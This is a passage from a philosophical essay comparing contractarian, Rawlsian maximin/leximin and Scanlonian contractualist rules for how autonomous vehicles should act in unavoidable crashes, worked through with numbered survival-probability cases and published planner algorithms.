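Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people should want the vehicle to swerve, because this more than triples their chance of survival. In PAVEMENT, the average chance of survival is 0.467 if the vehicle brakes and hits the two cyclists and 0.767 if it turns towards the bystander, so they should again want it to turn. In EQUAL, both averages are 0.65, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either side.

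*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* explains that Harsanyi's reason for assuming that everyone has an equal chance of being in any position differs from Gogoll and Müller's. Harsanyi imposes the assumption as a moral condition, to stop people from favouring themselves when they design a society. Gogoll and Müller avoid relying on a moral premise by presenting it as a fact about accidents. But that claim could be false, because people can be unsure where they will be in a crash without having an equal chance of being anywhere, and they know a good deal about how they travel.

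### Who gains from which rule?

To test the assumption in WALL, let *p* be a person's chance of being the passenger, given that they are one of the five people in the crash. Their chance of being one of the pedestrians is then 1 − *p*. Braking is better for them when

0.99p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.01p + 0.99(1 − p)

This simplifies to 1.92p > 0.94, so braking is better when *p* is above about 0.49.

| Chance of being the passenger | Survival if the vehicle brakes | Survival if the vehicle swerves |
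|---|---|---|
| 0 (never rides) | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 (equal chance of each position) | 0.238 | 0.794 |
| 0.6 (mostly rides) | 0.614 | 0.402 |
| 1 (never on foot near traffic) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gogoll and Müller's conclusion holds even if their assumption of equal chances is fairly far off. With equal chances, *p* is 0.2, and a person would have to be nearly four times as likely to be the passenger as to be any particular pedestrian to prefer braking. Many people who ride more than they walk would still want the vehicle to swerve. Not everyone could be above the threshold, because a WALL crash involves four pedestrians for every passenger.

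The number of pedestrians doesn't appear in the inequality. It matters only because someone who could be any of the people involved is more likely to be in a larger group. For someone who knows they will be the passenger, it makes no difference whether there are four pedestrians or one.

WALL makes harm minimisation look like a rule that favours pedestrians, because the pedestrians outnumber the passenger. To compare it with the alternatives, suppose there are two equally common kinds of crash. In one, the vehicle must kill either one passenger or four pedestrians, and in the other, either four passengers or one pedestrian. The table gives the risk of death for someone caught in one of these crashes, assuming that passengers are equally likely to be in any seat and pedestrians in any place on the road.

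| Person | Always protect occupants | Minimise harm | Always protect people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rides | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be inside or outside | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always rides | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Under harm minimisation everybody has the same risk, because two of the ten people in the two crashes die, always those in the smaller group. It is the best rule for anyone whose chance of being inside the vehicle is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second-best for everyone else. This makes it an attractive compromise, but not every self-interested person would choose it, because people whose chance is below 0.2 or above 0.8 know that another rule is better for them.

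People can also change their own odds. Someone who always commutes alone does worse under harm minimisation than the table suggests, because they are never part of a larger group. Gogoll and Müller wonder in a note whether their rule would encourage people to share cars to become less likely targets. They also consider whether people might pay others to ride with them, but think this is highly unlikely to matter.

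The hardest case for the argument is a person who never rides in an autonomous vehicle, whether because of poverty, a lack of local service or simple dislike. Non-riders bear some of the risk from these vehicles without getting a ride in return, and would want every vehicle to protect people outside it. Whether they can get this in a bargain depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. If owners would then be free to choose selfish settings, a non-rider's risk in the example is 1, and harm minimisation would greatly reduce it. If the vehicles could not use public roads without non-riders' consent, non-riders could demand more protection than harm minimisation gives. With selfish settings as the fallback, people who always ride give up complete protection in crashes involving pedestrians when they accept harm minimisation, though they gain some protection in collisions with other cars.

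Gogoll and Müller could reply that non-riders and habitual riders should set aside what they know about their own travel, which would restore equal chances and with them Harsanyi's result. But someone who takes a car everywhere will ask why they should, and the natural answer is that exploiting this knowledge would be unfair. That is a moral requirement of the sort Gogoll and Müller hoped to do without. Their argument is good for people who don't know their odds or whose odds are roughly even, but for others it needs a veil of ignorance and a reason to choose from behind it.

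### The survival lottery

Hübner and White's main objection in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* would hold even if everyone had equal chances. They point out that Harsanyi wrote about distributing goods, whereas Gogoll and Müller write about distributing deaths and injuries, and that self-interested reasoning about deaths can lead to conclusions most people refuse to accept.

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagines a society in which surgeons have perfected organ transplants. One patient, Y, needs a heart and another, Z, needs lungs, but no organs are available. Y and Z point out that doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person. To make this fair, they propose giving everybody a lottery number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs had come from natural deaths, a computer would pick a suitable donor at random,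 and doctors would kill that person for the organs.

The self-interested case for the lottery is the same as the case for turning towards the bystander in PAVEMENT. Of the three people involved, only the healthy one survives without the lottery, while the two patients survive with it, so the average chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Anyone who might turn out to be any of the three should therefore vote for it. Yet nearly everyone thinks the lottery is monstrous, and reasoning that supports a monstrous policy gives little support to a crash rule.

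Harris thought that the lottery might well increase everyone's chance of reaching old age, and he was not trying to make it look absurd. He wanted those who reject it to admit that Y and Z die as a result. A contractarian could likewise accept both policies, but the argument would then lose its main practical advantage, because it would no longer offer a rule that people with different moral views could all accept.

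Looking for a difference between the lottery and the crash rule is more promising. For example, a vehicle that brakes into the cyclists kills them itself, whereas doctors who refuse to operate did not cause their patients' illness. This may well matter morally, but Gogoll and Müller can't use it, because they have asked only how likely a person is to survive, and someone choosing on that basis doesn't care whether a car or a disease would kill them.

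The two policies would also affect people's behaviour differently. Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, defends the lottery against most moral objections but rejects it because it would weaken people's reasons to look after themselves. A member who ruined their heart with rich food could get a new one from somebody healthier. Harris would exclude patients who had brought their illness on themselves, but Singer thinks nobody could tell them apart from the rest because so many ordinary habits affect health.

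Pedestrians might respond similarly to a harm-minimising vehicle. If people knew that cars would swerve into a wall to avoid a group, groups might take less care when crossing, and careful passengers would be harmed as a result. In WALL, braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths per crash and swerving to 1.03, so harm minimisation would still save lives overall unless it made such crashes about 3.7 times as common. Pedestrians already have strong reasons not to step in front of cars, most of which are not in an unavoidable collision and may not even be autonomous. Singer's objection therefore seems weaker against the crash rule than against the lottery, though it could matter when the expected deaths from braking and swerving are closer.

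Utilitarians usually reject killing a healthy hospital visitor for organs because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović argues that a mandatory crash rule would frighten people more, because a suitable donor seldom happens to be in the right hospital, while nearly everyone uses or crosses a road daily. This argument overlooks how much rarer unavoidable collisions are than everyday exposure to traffic. He also considers the reply that people put up with ordinary road deaths without constant dread and should worry less if a rule reduced them. He answers that one could defend the lottery in the same way, and people would still find it terrifying.

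Bracanović would instead give vehicles no rule for choosing between lives. He accepts that a mandatory harm-minimising rule would prevent more deaths, but thinks the moral damage is too great. If the outcome in the two-car example didn't depend on how many people were in each car, Johanna's risk would be 1/2, the same as when everyone is selfish. She would not accept this out of self-interest unless she also cared about how she might die.

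### Can the agreement exempt bystanders?

Most people who reject the lottery would also say that a car must not drive onto the pavement and kill someone to save people on the road. Gogoll and Müller seem open to such a limit, and leave undecided whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles. Hübner and White reply that nothing in the argument would justify leaving anyone out. A person who might be in any position in an accident is as likely to be the bystander as to be either of the cyclists. Exempting the bystander lowers average survival in PAVEMENT from 0.767 to 0.467, so a person who wants the best chance of survival must vote against the exemption. Hübner and White themselves think that people uninvolved in an impending crash have a special claim to protection, even when protecting them lowers average survival.

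Real people's travel habits can produce an exemption, but an arbitrary one. Let *b* be the chance of being the bystander in PAVEMENT. Then braking is better for oneself when

0.2(1 − b) + b > (1 − b) + 0.3b

which holds when *b* is above about 0.53. Someone who never cycles would therefore want the vehicle to stay off the pavement. In a city with few cyclists, such people could easily be a majority, but in a city where nearly everyone cycles they might not be. Yet the bystander's complaint about being run down on the pavement is presumably the same in both.

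Another option, suggested by Singer, is to make the lottery voluntary. Only members of a "mutual benefit society" could receive organs or be required to give them. Passengers could similarly agree that their cars would minimise deaths among passengers, but no car could save a member by endangering someone who had not joined. An identity-blind vehicle can't check whether a pedestrian is a member, so it would have to treat everyone on foot as an outsider. That protects the bystander, and it fits the earlier finding that the prisoners' dilemma exists only between people in cars. It doesn't settle what to do in PAVEMENT if the cyclists and the bystander are all outsiders, or in WALL, where swerving would sacrifice a member to save four outsiders.

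The contractarian's best reply, I think, is that people want more from an agreement than the highest chance of survival.

They also want places where they can feel safe. Hübner and White mention people who want to be sure that nobody will ever target them in some positions, and a self-interested person can put a value on that assurance.

Exempting bystanders may add only a small risk. Suppose each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance, over a lifetime, of being one of the three people in a crash like PAVEMENT. The exemption lowers the average chance of surviving such a crash by 0.3, so it adds 3 in a million to each person's lifetime risk of death. In return, everyone can walk on the pavement, or let a child play there, knowing that no car will steer at them on purpose. People often accept risks of that size for much smaller benefits. The same reasoning would lead them to reject the lottery, since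 few would want to live knowing that a hospital might summon them.

Harris anticipated this appeal to security. He replied that the chance of having to donate might be smaller than the chance of dying on the roads, which doesn't worry most people much, and that lives might be more secure under the lottery. He also rejected the argument that "third parties" should be exempt because Y and Z will die anyway. They will die anyway only if society rejects the lottery, which is the question at issue. Likewise, the cyclists in PAVEMENT will die only if the rule is to brake.

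Harris is right that an exemption makes people less safe on average, but a person can reasonably care about more than the average. A pavement that cars never enter deliberately is a refuge that people can plan around and decide when to use. A slightly lower risk spread over every place they might be doesn't give them that choice. This answers Harris on self-interested grounds, provided that people value a refuge enough to accept a higher average risk in exchange.

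However, passengers can ask for security too. Many would give up something to know that their own car will never drive them into a wall. Exempting the passenger in WALL lowers average survival by 0.556, nearly twice the reduction from exempting the bystander in PAVEMENT, so people might agree to protect bystanders and not passengers. But they might also be more afraid of their own car than of somebody else's, in which case they could agree to protect both, or only the passenger. Once fears count as well as survival chances, the rule that self-interested people would agree to depends on how strong those fears are and how often each kind of crash happens.

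## Would people who did not know their place protect whoever is worst off?

Self-interested people disagree about crash rules partly because they know how they travel. John Rawls's original position removes that knowledge. It is an imagined meeting at which people choose the principles they will live under from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), they know general facts about economics, psychology and social organisation, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, generation, religion or idea of a good life.

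Rawls gave three reasons why the parties would follow maximin and protect whoever is worst off. They cannot work out the odds of being in any position. They care much more about securing a decent minimum than about anything they might gain above it. And other choices could leave them in a position they could not accept, such as slavery. For society as a whole, Rawls thought this reasoning supported equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where they benefit the least advantaged.

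Only one of these reasons applies easily to a crash. In WALL, a vehicle can brake into four pedestrians or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger. The worst-off person's chance of survival is 0.05 or 0.01, depending on the option, and hardly anyone would call either an acceptable minimum. The case for maximin therefore has to depend on the parties not knowing the odds.

Rawls used maximin to choose principles for society's basic institutions, and wrote in 1974 that it was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. The philosopher Derek Leben thinks it can also guide individual decisions, including those of machines. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he holds that morality exists to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and that the original position works because "anonymity produces cooperation". People who don't know which person they are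 have no competing interests.

### Leben's algorithm

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Leben's earlier paper, turns maximin into a procedure that a vehicle could run:

1. List the people at risk and the available manoeuvres.
2. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
3. Find the lowest of these probabilities for each manoeuvre.
4. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest.
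5. If there is a tie, set the tied figures aside and compare the next lowest.
6. If nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

If sᵢ(a) is person *i*'s probability of survival under manoeuvre *a*, steps 3 and 4 tell the vehicle to choose the *a* that maximises

minᵢ sᵢ(a)

In WALL, the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the vehicle brakes (for each pedestrian) and 0.01 if it swerves (for the passenger). The vehicle therefore brakes, although the expected number of deaths is 3.81 if it brakes and 1.03 if it swerves. It would also brake for forty pedestrians, because the lowest chance of survival would still be 0.05, although about 38 people would then die.

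A small change in the estimates reverses the result. If each pedestrian had a 0.01 chance of surviving the impact and the passenger a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall, the vehicle would swerve. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a utilitarian would swerve in both versions. The vehicle would need very good data to tell the two versions apart. Leben proposes estimating survival from records of similar crashes, so that one survivor in a hundred gives a probability of 0.01. But if five people survived a hundred crashes of one kind and one person survived a hundred of another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

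Maximin doesn't always favour staying on course. In PAVEMENT, the lowest chance of survival is 0.2 if the vehicle brakes into the two cyclists and 0.3 if it turns towards the bystander, so the vehicle drives onto the pavement. The choice doesn't depend on who was already in danger. If the bystander's chance were 0.19, the vehicle would brake.

Leben's version is also only partly identity-blind. He excludes social facts such as race, religion and occupation, and criticises the Moral Machine survey for describing victims as homeless people, criminals or executives. But he would let a vehicle use age and size, because they affect a person's chance of survival. When the vehicle can't detect age or size, he suggests using default values based on averages. A fully identity-blind version would always use those defaults.

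### When the lowest figures tie

If the outcomes in WALL were certain, braking would kill all four pedestrians and swerving would kill the passenger. The lowest figure would then be 0 for both options, and the result would depend on how many zeros the vehicle sets aside in step 5.

In the 2017 paper, Leben set aside every survival probability equal to the tied minimum, a procedure he later named Maximin+. This removes four zeros from braking and one from swerving, leaving only people who are certain to survive. The two manoeuvres then rank equally, so the vehicle chooses at random between four deaths and one. Leximin removes only one zero from each side, which leaves three for braking and none for swerving, so the vehicle swerves.

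Leben switched from Maximin+ to leximin in *Ethics for Robots* because he had noticed a flaw in his earlier rule, although he still thinks Rawls would have preferred it. If one option gives three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good and another gives them 1, 1 and 2, Maximin+ ranks the options equally, even though the second person does better under the first and nobody does worse. It removes every 1, then every 2, and has nothing left to compare. Leximin removes only one 1 from each option and then ranks the first higher, because its next-lowest figure is 2 rather than 1. Leben proves that leximin always ranks an option higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

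| Case | Harm minimisation | Maximin+ (Leben 2017) | Leximin (Leben 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
| WALL with 0.05 and 0.01 exchanged | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| WALL with certain deaths | Swerve | Coin toss | Swerve |
| PAVEMENT | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| EQUAL | Tie | Coin toss | Coin toss |

Leximin also gives a good result in the case of the child and mother: a coin toss between left and right. Paulo and colleagues had to combine two rules to get that result.

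However, leximin takes account of numbers only when there is an exact tie. If the four pedestrians would certainly die if the vehicle braked, and the passenger would certainly die if it swerved, the vehicle swerves and saves the four. But if each pedestrian had even a 0.001 chance of surviving the impact, the vehicle would brake and almost certainly kill all four.

Exact ties will be rare if a vehicle calculates probabilities to several decimal places, but its designers could create more by rounding. If the vehicle treated every chance below 0.1 as equal, WALL would begin with a tie, and leximin would then save the four pedestrians. Rounding has some appeal because the data can't support fine distinctions. But people behind the veil would have to agree on the width of the bands, and similar reversals would occur at every boundary between bands.

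### Should the parties know the odds?

John Harsanyi, who argued for average utility, thought maximin was a mistake even behind a veil of ignorance. Leben illustrates the dispute with a game he calls Reverse Russian Roulette. Six people can have 10 units each, or one of them can have 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six gets 10 units from the first arrangement and an average of 20 from the second. Harsanyi would therefore choose the second, while Rawls would choose the first because the worst-off person gets 10 units instead of nothing.

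Leben accepts that Harsanyi is right if the parties know how many people are in each position, but he argues that they should not know this. Behind what he calls a thick veil, the parties know which outcomes are possible but not how many people get each one. They can't calculate an expected value, so they choose to protect whoever would be worst off.

He hides the numbers to protect minorities. Parties who know that one person in a society of fifty is paralysed can treat paralysis as a 2% risk and give it little weight, but if they have no idea of the number, they have to take it as seriously as any other position. The aim is sympathetic, but impartiality doesn't require hiding the number. A person with an equal chance of being each of the five people in WALL already can't favour anyone. Hiding the number gives extra weight to positions that few people occupy, and someone who cares only about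 their own survival has no reason to want that.

The thick veil is also hard to reconcile with what the parties may know. They are allowed general facts about the world, which seem to include the fact that groups of pedestrians often outnumber the people in a car. The chance of surviving an impact at 50 km/h, which Leben's procedure needs, also seems to be a general fact.

Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and several of his objections concern this treatment of odds. One, which he credits to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, starts from Rawls's view that the parties distribute primary goods, meaning things that people need whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but it is not obvious that a *probability* of survival is one. Someone with a 0.05 chance of living doesn't have a twentieth of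 a life, so the parties are choosing between gambles on a primary good.

Under Leben's rule, the parties are therefore cautious about only one kind of uncertainty. They ignore the odds of being a pedestrian and consider only the worst position, but they use a pedestrian's odds of survival without adjustment. If they were equally cautious about both, they would consider only the worst outcome, which is death whichever way the vehicle goes, and would have no reason to prefer braking or swerving. If they used both sets of odds, they would agree with Harsanyi.

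The book partly answers this by treating health as the primary good and measuring an injury's severity by the probability of survival. An impact that kills half its victims is worse for a person than one that kills a tenth, even before anyone knows who will live. This explains why survival probabilities matter within a position, but not why the parties should ignore the odds of being in that position.

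Keeling also argues that the rule conflicts with a standard assumption of expected utility theory. If a person prefers C to B and B to A, the continuity axiom holds that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In symbols, there is a probability *p* such that

pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

where ~ means that the person is indifferent. Let A, B and C be survival chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.99. Now compare a rule that gives everyone 0.05 with one that gives 0.99 to all but one person in a million, who gets 0.01. Maximin selects the first rule, and would do so however rare the unlucky position became. A person whose preferences satisfied the axiom would switch to the second rule once the position was rare enough, and it is hard to imagine anyone refusing.

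A defender of Leben can reply that the axiom applies to gambles with known odds and that the thick veil hides the odds. This reply is consistent, but it makes the whole case for maximin depend on the thick veil. Leximin then weakens that case, because a vehicle can't break ties by setting aside one figure at a time unless it knows how many people have the tied figure. As Keeling notes, leximin with complete information saves the larger group when the choice is between one life and several, and Leben's original coin toss depended on withholding some of that information.

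Leben admits that the number of people matters here, because if you could be anybody, it matters whether two people do well or only one. He limits this to equal losses so that many small benefits can't outweigh one person's ruin. That is a good reason not to let a thousand people's bruises outweigh a death. In WALL, though, the losses on both sides are nearly total. It seems arbitrary for the number of pedestrians to matter when everyone's chance of survival is 0, but not when theirs is 0.05 and the passenger's is 0.01.

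Leben also defends leximin in a way that doesn't depend on what the parties know. He judges moral theories by whether they lead people to cooperate in situations such as the Prisoners' Dilemma, and argues that leximin always does. Maximising the total payoff can fail, since one player may gain more from exploiting the other than the other loses. But people in an unavoidable collision have nothing to cooperate over. Whatever the vehicle does, someone loses and gets nothing in return, so a theory's success in cooperation games is at best indirect evidence about what the vehicle should do.

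If the parties chose one rule for all crashes together, they would have something to cooperate over. In the earlier example with two equally common crashes, harm minimisation gave everybody the same fairly low risk, while each of the other two rules left some people certain to die. A party who wanted to protect the worst-off road user would therefore choose harm minimisation.

Applying maximin to the whole policy is closer to what Rawls had in mind, and it suits a crash rule because the rule governs a fleet. Leben might object, since he applies leximin to sequences of events as well as to single ones, and doesn't let later benefits cancel a terrible harm, even when the same person receives them, unless that person consents. But a pedestrian who accepts a small risk to avoid a larger one has not yet suffered a terrible harm. The disagreement is about whether the rule should be fair in the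 risks people face beforehand or in each emergency, and the original position alone doesn't settle it.

### Worst off compared with what?

Being worst off can mean ending up with the least or losing the most. Leben imagines six people whose health is scored from 0 to 100. One person starts at 90 and the others at 5. One action would bring everyone to 30. The other would leave the healthy person no worse off and raise the rest to 10. If we judge by where people end up, the first action is better because the lowest score is 30 instead of 10. But it takes 60 points from the healthy person, and Leben thinks a contractarian should prefer the second action because it makes nobody worse off.

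For a crash, the result depends on the starting point from which losses are measured. If that is everyone's health before the impact, little changes. In WALL, braking lowers each pedestrian's chance of survival by 0.94 and swerving lowers the passenger's by 0.98, so the vehicle still brakes. In PAVEMENT, the vehicle still turns towards the bystander.

The results are very different if the starting point is what would happen on the vehicle's present course. Braking in PAVEMENT then makes nobody worse off, because the cyclists already had only a 0.2 chance of survival, while swerving lowers the bystander's chance by 0.7. The vehicle therefore brakes, as it would in both versions of WALL. Maximin becomes a rule against making anyone worse off than they already were, which protects bystanders and is much less sensitive to small errors in the estimates. Leben probably intends the earlier starting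 point, since a cyclist whom the vehicle has not yet hit is still healthy. Someone who wanted to protect the bystander within his theory could choose the later one, but would need a reason for treating the cyclists' danger as already settled.

The same ambiguity affects his suggestion about age. Leben considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by the years of healthy life they have left, though he describes this as "skating on thin ice" for a follower of Rawls. Suppose a vehicle must hit either a person with 30 healthy years left or one with 5, and whoever is hit has a 0.5 chance of surviving. Hitting the younger person leaves them with 15 expected years and the older person with 5. Hitting the older person leaves them with 2.5 and the younger person with 30. Maximin applied to these totals spares the older person, because the lowest total is then 5 rather than 2.5. Applied to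 losses, it spares the younger person, who would lose 15 years if hit, while the older person would lose 2.5. An identity-blind rule avoids the problem because it leaves out life expectancy.

### Does the rule reward being unprotected?

In WALL, the vehicle brakes because swerving would leave the passenger with a lower chance of survival than anyone would have if it braked. Suppose a better airbag raised the passenger's chance of surviving the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest chance of survival from swerving would then exceed the 0.05 from braking, so the vehicle would swerve, and the passenger's actual chance of survival would fall from 0.99 to 0.06.

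Helmets raise a similar problem. In *Slate* in 2016, the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick objected that steering towards motorcyclists who wear helmets is unfair and might discourage people from wearing them.

Leben calls the worry that riders would have an incentive to give up helmets "silly", because a rider is much more likely to have an ordinary crash than to be one of two people a car must choose between. Kirkpatrick cites an estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%, which supports Leben's argument. Even at 22%, riding without a helmet would be safer only if the risk of being killed for wearing one were more than a fifth of an unhelmeted rider's total risk of death. The same argument applies to airbags.

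His answer to the charge of unfairness is less convincing. He says that the vehicle doesn't target or punish anyone, since its aim is to raise the lowest chance of survival. He adds that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its results are fair by definition. A rider who is hit because they wore a helmet can accept that nobody intended a punishment and still object to a rule that made their precaution a reason to hit them. His second argument depends on people in the original position choosing leximin, which is disputed.

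Harm minimisation has the same problem with helmets, but the problem is more severe under maximin. A harm-minimising vehicle considers the rider's protection along with everyone else's. Under maximin, one very exposed person can determine the manoeuvre, however many better-protected people it endangers. Leben responds to the objection that this sacrifices too many lives by saying that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but some results are worse than others, and in WALL this one is an average of 2.78 extra deaths per crash.

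### Maximin as one consideration among several

Leben suggested testing his rule in simulations of millions of journeys. He predicted that vehicles that minimise the total risk to everyone would have fewer collisions, while vehicles that minimise the highest individual risk might have fewer fatal ones. Most of the difference would come from ordinary driving. For example, a car travelling between a lorry and a cyclist shifts risk from one person to another whenever it moves slightly left or right.

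Engineers in Munich have built maximin into software that makes such choices. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that repeatedly generates possible paths and estimates the risk each one imposes on every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate is based on US crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle, point of impact and whether the person is in a vehicle. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

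The planner first discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, if it has any alternative. It then gives each remaining path a cost, which in normal driving also covers comfort and progress. When no acceptable path is left, as in an unavoidable collision, only the cost of risk counts:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights *w* determine how much each term matters. J_B is the average risk to all road users, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M is the maximin term, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people responsible for the danger, such as those who have broken a traffic rule. Every motor vehicle counts as slightly responsible because it brings danger to the road.

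Unlike Leben's rule, the maximin term ignores probability, so it ranks a one in a thousand chance of a harm of 0.9 as worse than a certain harm of 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues want at least one term to reflect how bad a collision could be, even if it is unlikely. The other terms account for probability, which keeps remote possibilities from preventing the planner from acting.

WALL shows how much influence the maximin term has. The table treats the collisions as certain, uses the probability of death as the harm, sets γ to 1 and leaves out responsibility.

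| Cost term | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.762 | 0.206 |
| Inequality of risk | 0.376 | 0.392 |
| Greatest harm | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Total with equal weights | 2.088 | 1.588 |

The planner would swerve, because swerving has the lower total cost. The inequality and maximin terms slightly favour braking, but the average risk strongly favours swerving. Braking would have the lower cost only if the maximin term had more than about 13 times the weight of each of the others. A weighted sum like this avoids the sharp reversals of Leben's rule, since swapping the 0.05 and the 0.01 changes the costs slightly without changing the decision. However, it does not give the worst-off person absolute priority.

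Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, with equal weights, to a selfish one that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner imposed much less risk than the selfish one on people outside the vehicle, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and only slightly more on its own occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

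The results for harm in the simulated accidents were less clear-cut. The ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the vehicle as a whole, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also didn't react to the vehicle, so the test left out the responsibility term. The experiment is decent evidence that a planner can protect others without making its occupants much less safe, but it isn't evidence for maximin in particular, because the formula also included total risk and equality.

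Someone also has to choose the weights. In the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) took them from an experiment on the public's preferences. That is a reasonable way to find a compromise, but the participants, unlike Rawls's parties, knew who they were.

Later work has moved further from maximin. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the Munich approach to risk to train a driving system by trial and error on recorded traffic. They replayed rare dangerous moments more often during training. The system reduced risk more than those they compared it with and still drove well. But its training limits the *expected* total of risk over time, so a policy could stay within the limit while occasionally putting one person at very high risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026)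 compared planners that considered risk from different road users' points of view. The planner that balanced everybody's risks reduced the total most, but slightly increased the risk to its own vehicle.

Another group keeps maximin but limits when it applies. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, describe three restrictions that Nelson de Moura derived from Rawls in a 2021 thesis. The vehicle must follow the traffic code, even in a dilemma. It must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, so it may never drive onto the pavement. Within those limits, it should minimise the largest expected harm to any one person, as long as the harm to everyone else stays below a danger threshold.

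In PAVEMENT, these restrictions make the vehicle brake, whereas Leben's rule would make it hit the bystander. The reason given is that bystanders may not know about the danger and did not choose to take part in it. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from maximin. People behind the veil would need to care about something besides raising the lowest chance of survival, perhaps having somewhere safe from cars.

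The threshold also changes WALL. If the vehicle brakes, one pedestrian has the largest expected harm, but the other three are in just as much danger and far above any reasonable threshold. If it swerves, only the passenger is above the threshold. The vehicle should therefore swerve if the traffic code allows it. The threshold makes the number of people in danger matter again to some extent, without adding up small harms. This is roughly what Leben wanted from leximin, but the threshold doesn't need an exact tie.

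Evans and colleagues would set the threshold by the probability of serious injury, but they say the detailed crash data this requires are not widely available. When the vehicle can't keep people below the threshold, they rank people by the strength of their claims to safety. The ranking can reflect age or gender as well as the type of road user. An identity-blind version could use only facts such as whether someone is on foot or in a car, and the parties behind the veil would then have to agree on how much each fact should count.

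## Which crash rules could no one reasonably reject?

Behind a veil of ignorance, people protect both passengers and pedestrians because they might turn out to be either. In T. M. Scanlon's theory, they know who they are, and the question is what each could object to. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. A crash rule is a principle for general conduct, so it must be one that none of the people affected could reasonably reject, whether they are the passenger, the people in the road or the bystander on the pavement.

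In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon says he somewhat regrets naming his theory contractualism, because the name suggests that morality depends on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it depends on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles. A passenger can't reject a rule merely because it is bad for passengers, since the objection must also be strong enough given what pedestrians would lose without the rule. Scanlon contrasts this with Gerald Gaus's theory, which requires every citizen to prefer a principle, by their own standards, to having no principle at all. Under that requirement, a single motorist who cared nothing for pedestrians might be able to veto a rule that protected them.

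### One complaint at a time

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) sets out two conditions on reasonable rejection. The individualist restriction admits only complaints that a single person could make on their own behalf, so nobody can add up the complaints of a group. Under the greater burden principle, you cannot reasonably reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is about death, and the strongest complaint against sparing him is about slight discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people would benefit.

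A complaint against a crash rule comes from a standpoint, which consists of the reasons that people in certain circumstances normally have for wanting things. A pedestrian's complaint is that of someone on foot who might die, whether the pedestrian is a surgeon or a burglar. Identity is therefore largely irrelevant to the test. But frailty is also a circumstance that gives people reasons, so a ban on considering it would need a separate argument.

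In WALL, the passenger would lose slightly more from swerving (0.98 in chance of survival) than each pedestrian would from braking (0.94). A rule that always prevented the larger individual loss would have the vehicle brake, as maximin does, but the greater burden principle applies only when one burden is *much* greater, and a difference of 0.04 is too small. The two complaints are close enough to count as equal, so the remaining question is whether it matters that four people share one of them.

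### Four against one

If nobody may combine complaints, four equal complaints seem no stronger than one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted something like this in 1977, when he said he would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. Scanlon wanted to save the larger group without adding up complaints. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) traces Scanlon's argument to Frances Kamm.

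Suppose a vehicle must kill either Ada, its passenger, or Ben, a pedestrian. Their complaints against being killed are equally strong. Now suppose Carl is standing next to Ben, so the vehicle must kill either Ada or both men. If the rule still allows the vehicle to kill the two men, or to toss a coin, Carl can object that it treats the case as if he were not there. Ada can't make this objection to a rule that saves the men, because her claim counted in balancing Ben's, and without it there would have been no conflict. Carl's complaint, which he can make on his own behalf, therefore breaks the tie.

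Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that Carl's claim, taken alone, is no stronger than Ada's. It tips the decision only because Ben's claim is already on the same side, which looks like comparing a pair with an individual. Jens Timmermann's 2004 objection is harder to answer. He proposed a lottery in which each person has one ticket and the rescuer saves the person whose ticket is drawn, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. When Carl joins Ben, their side's chance of rescue rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so Carl's presence makes a difference and Ada still has a chance.

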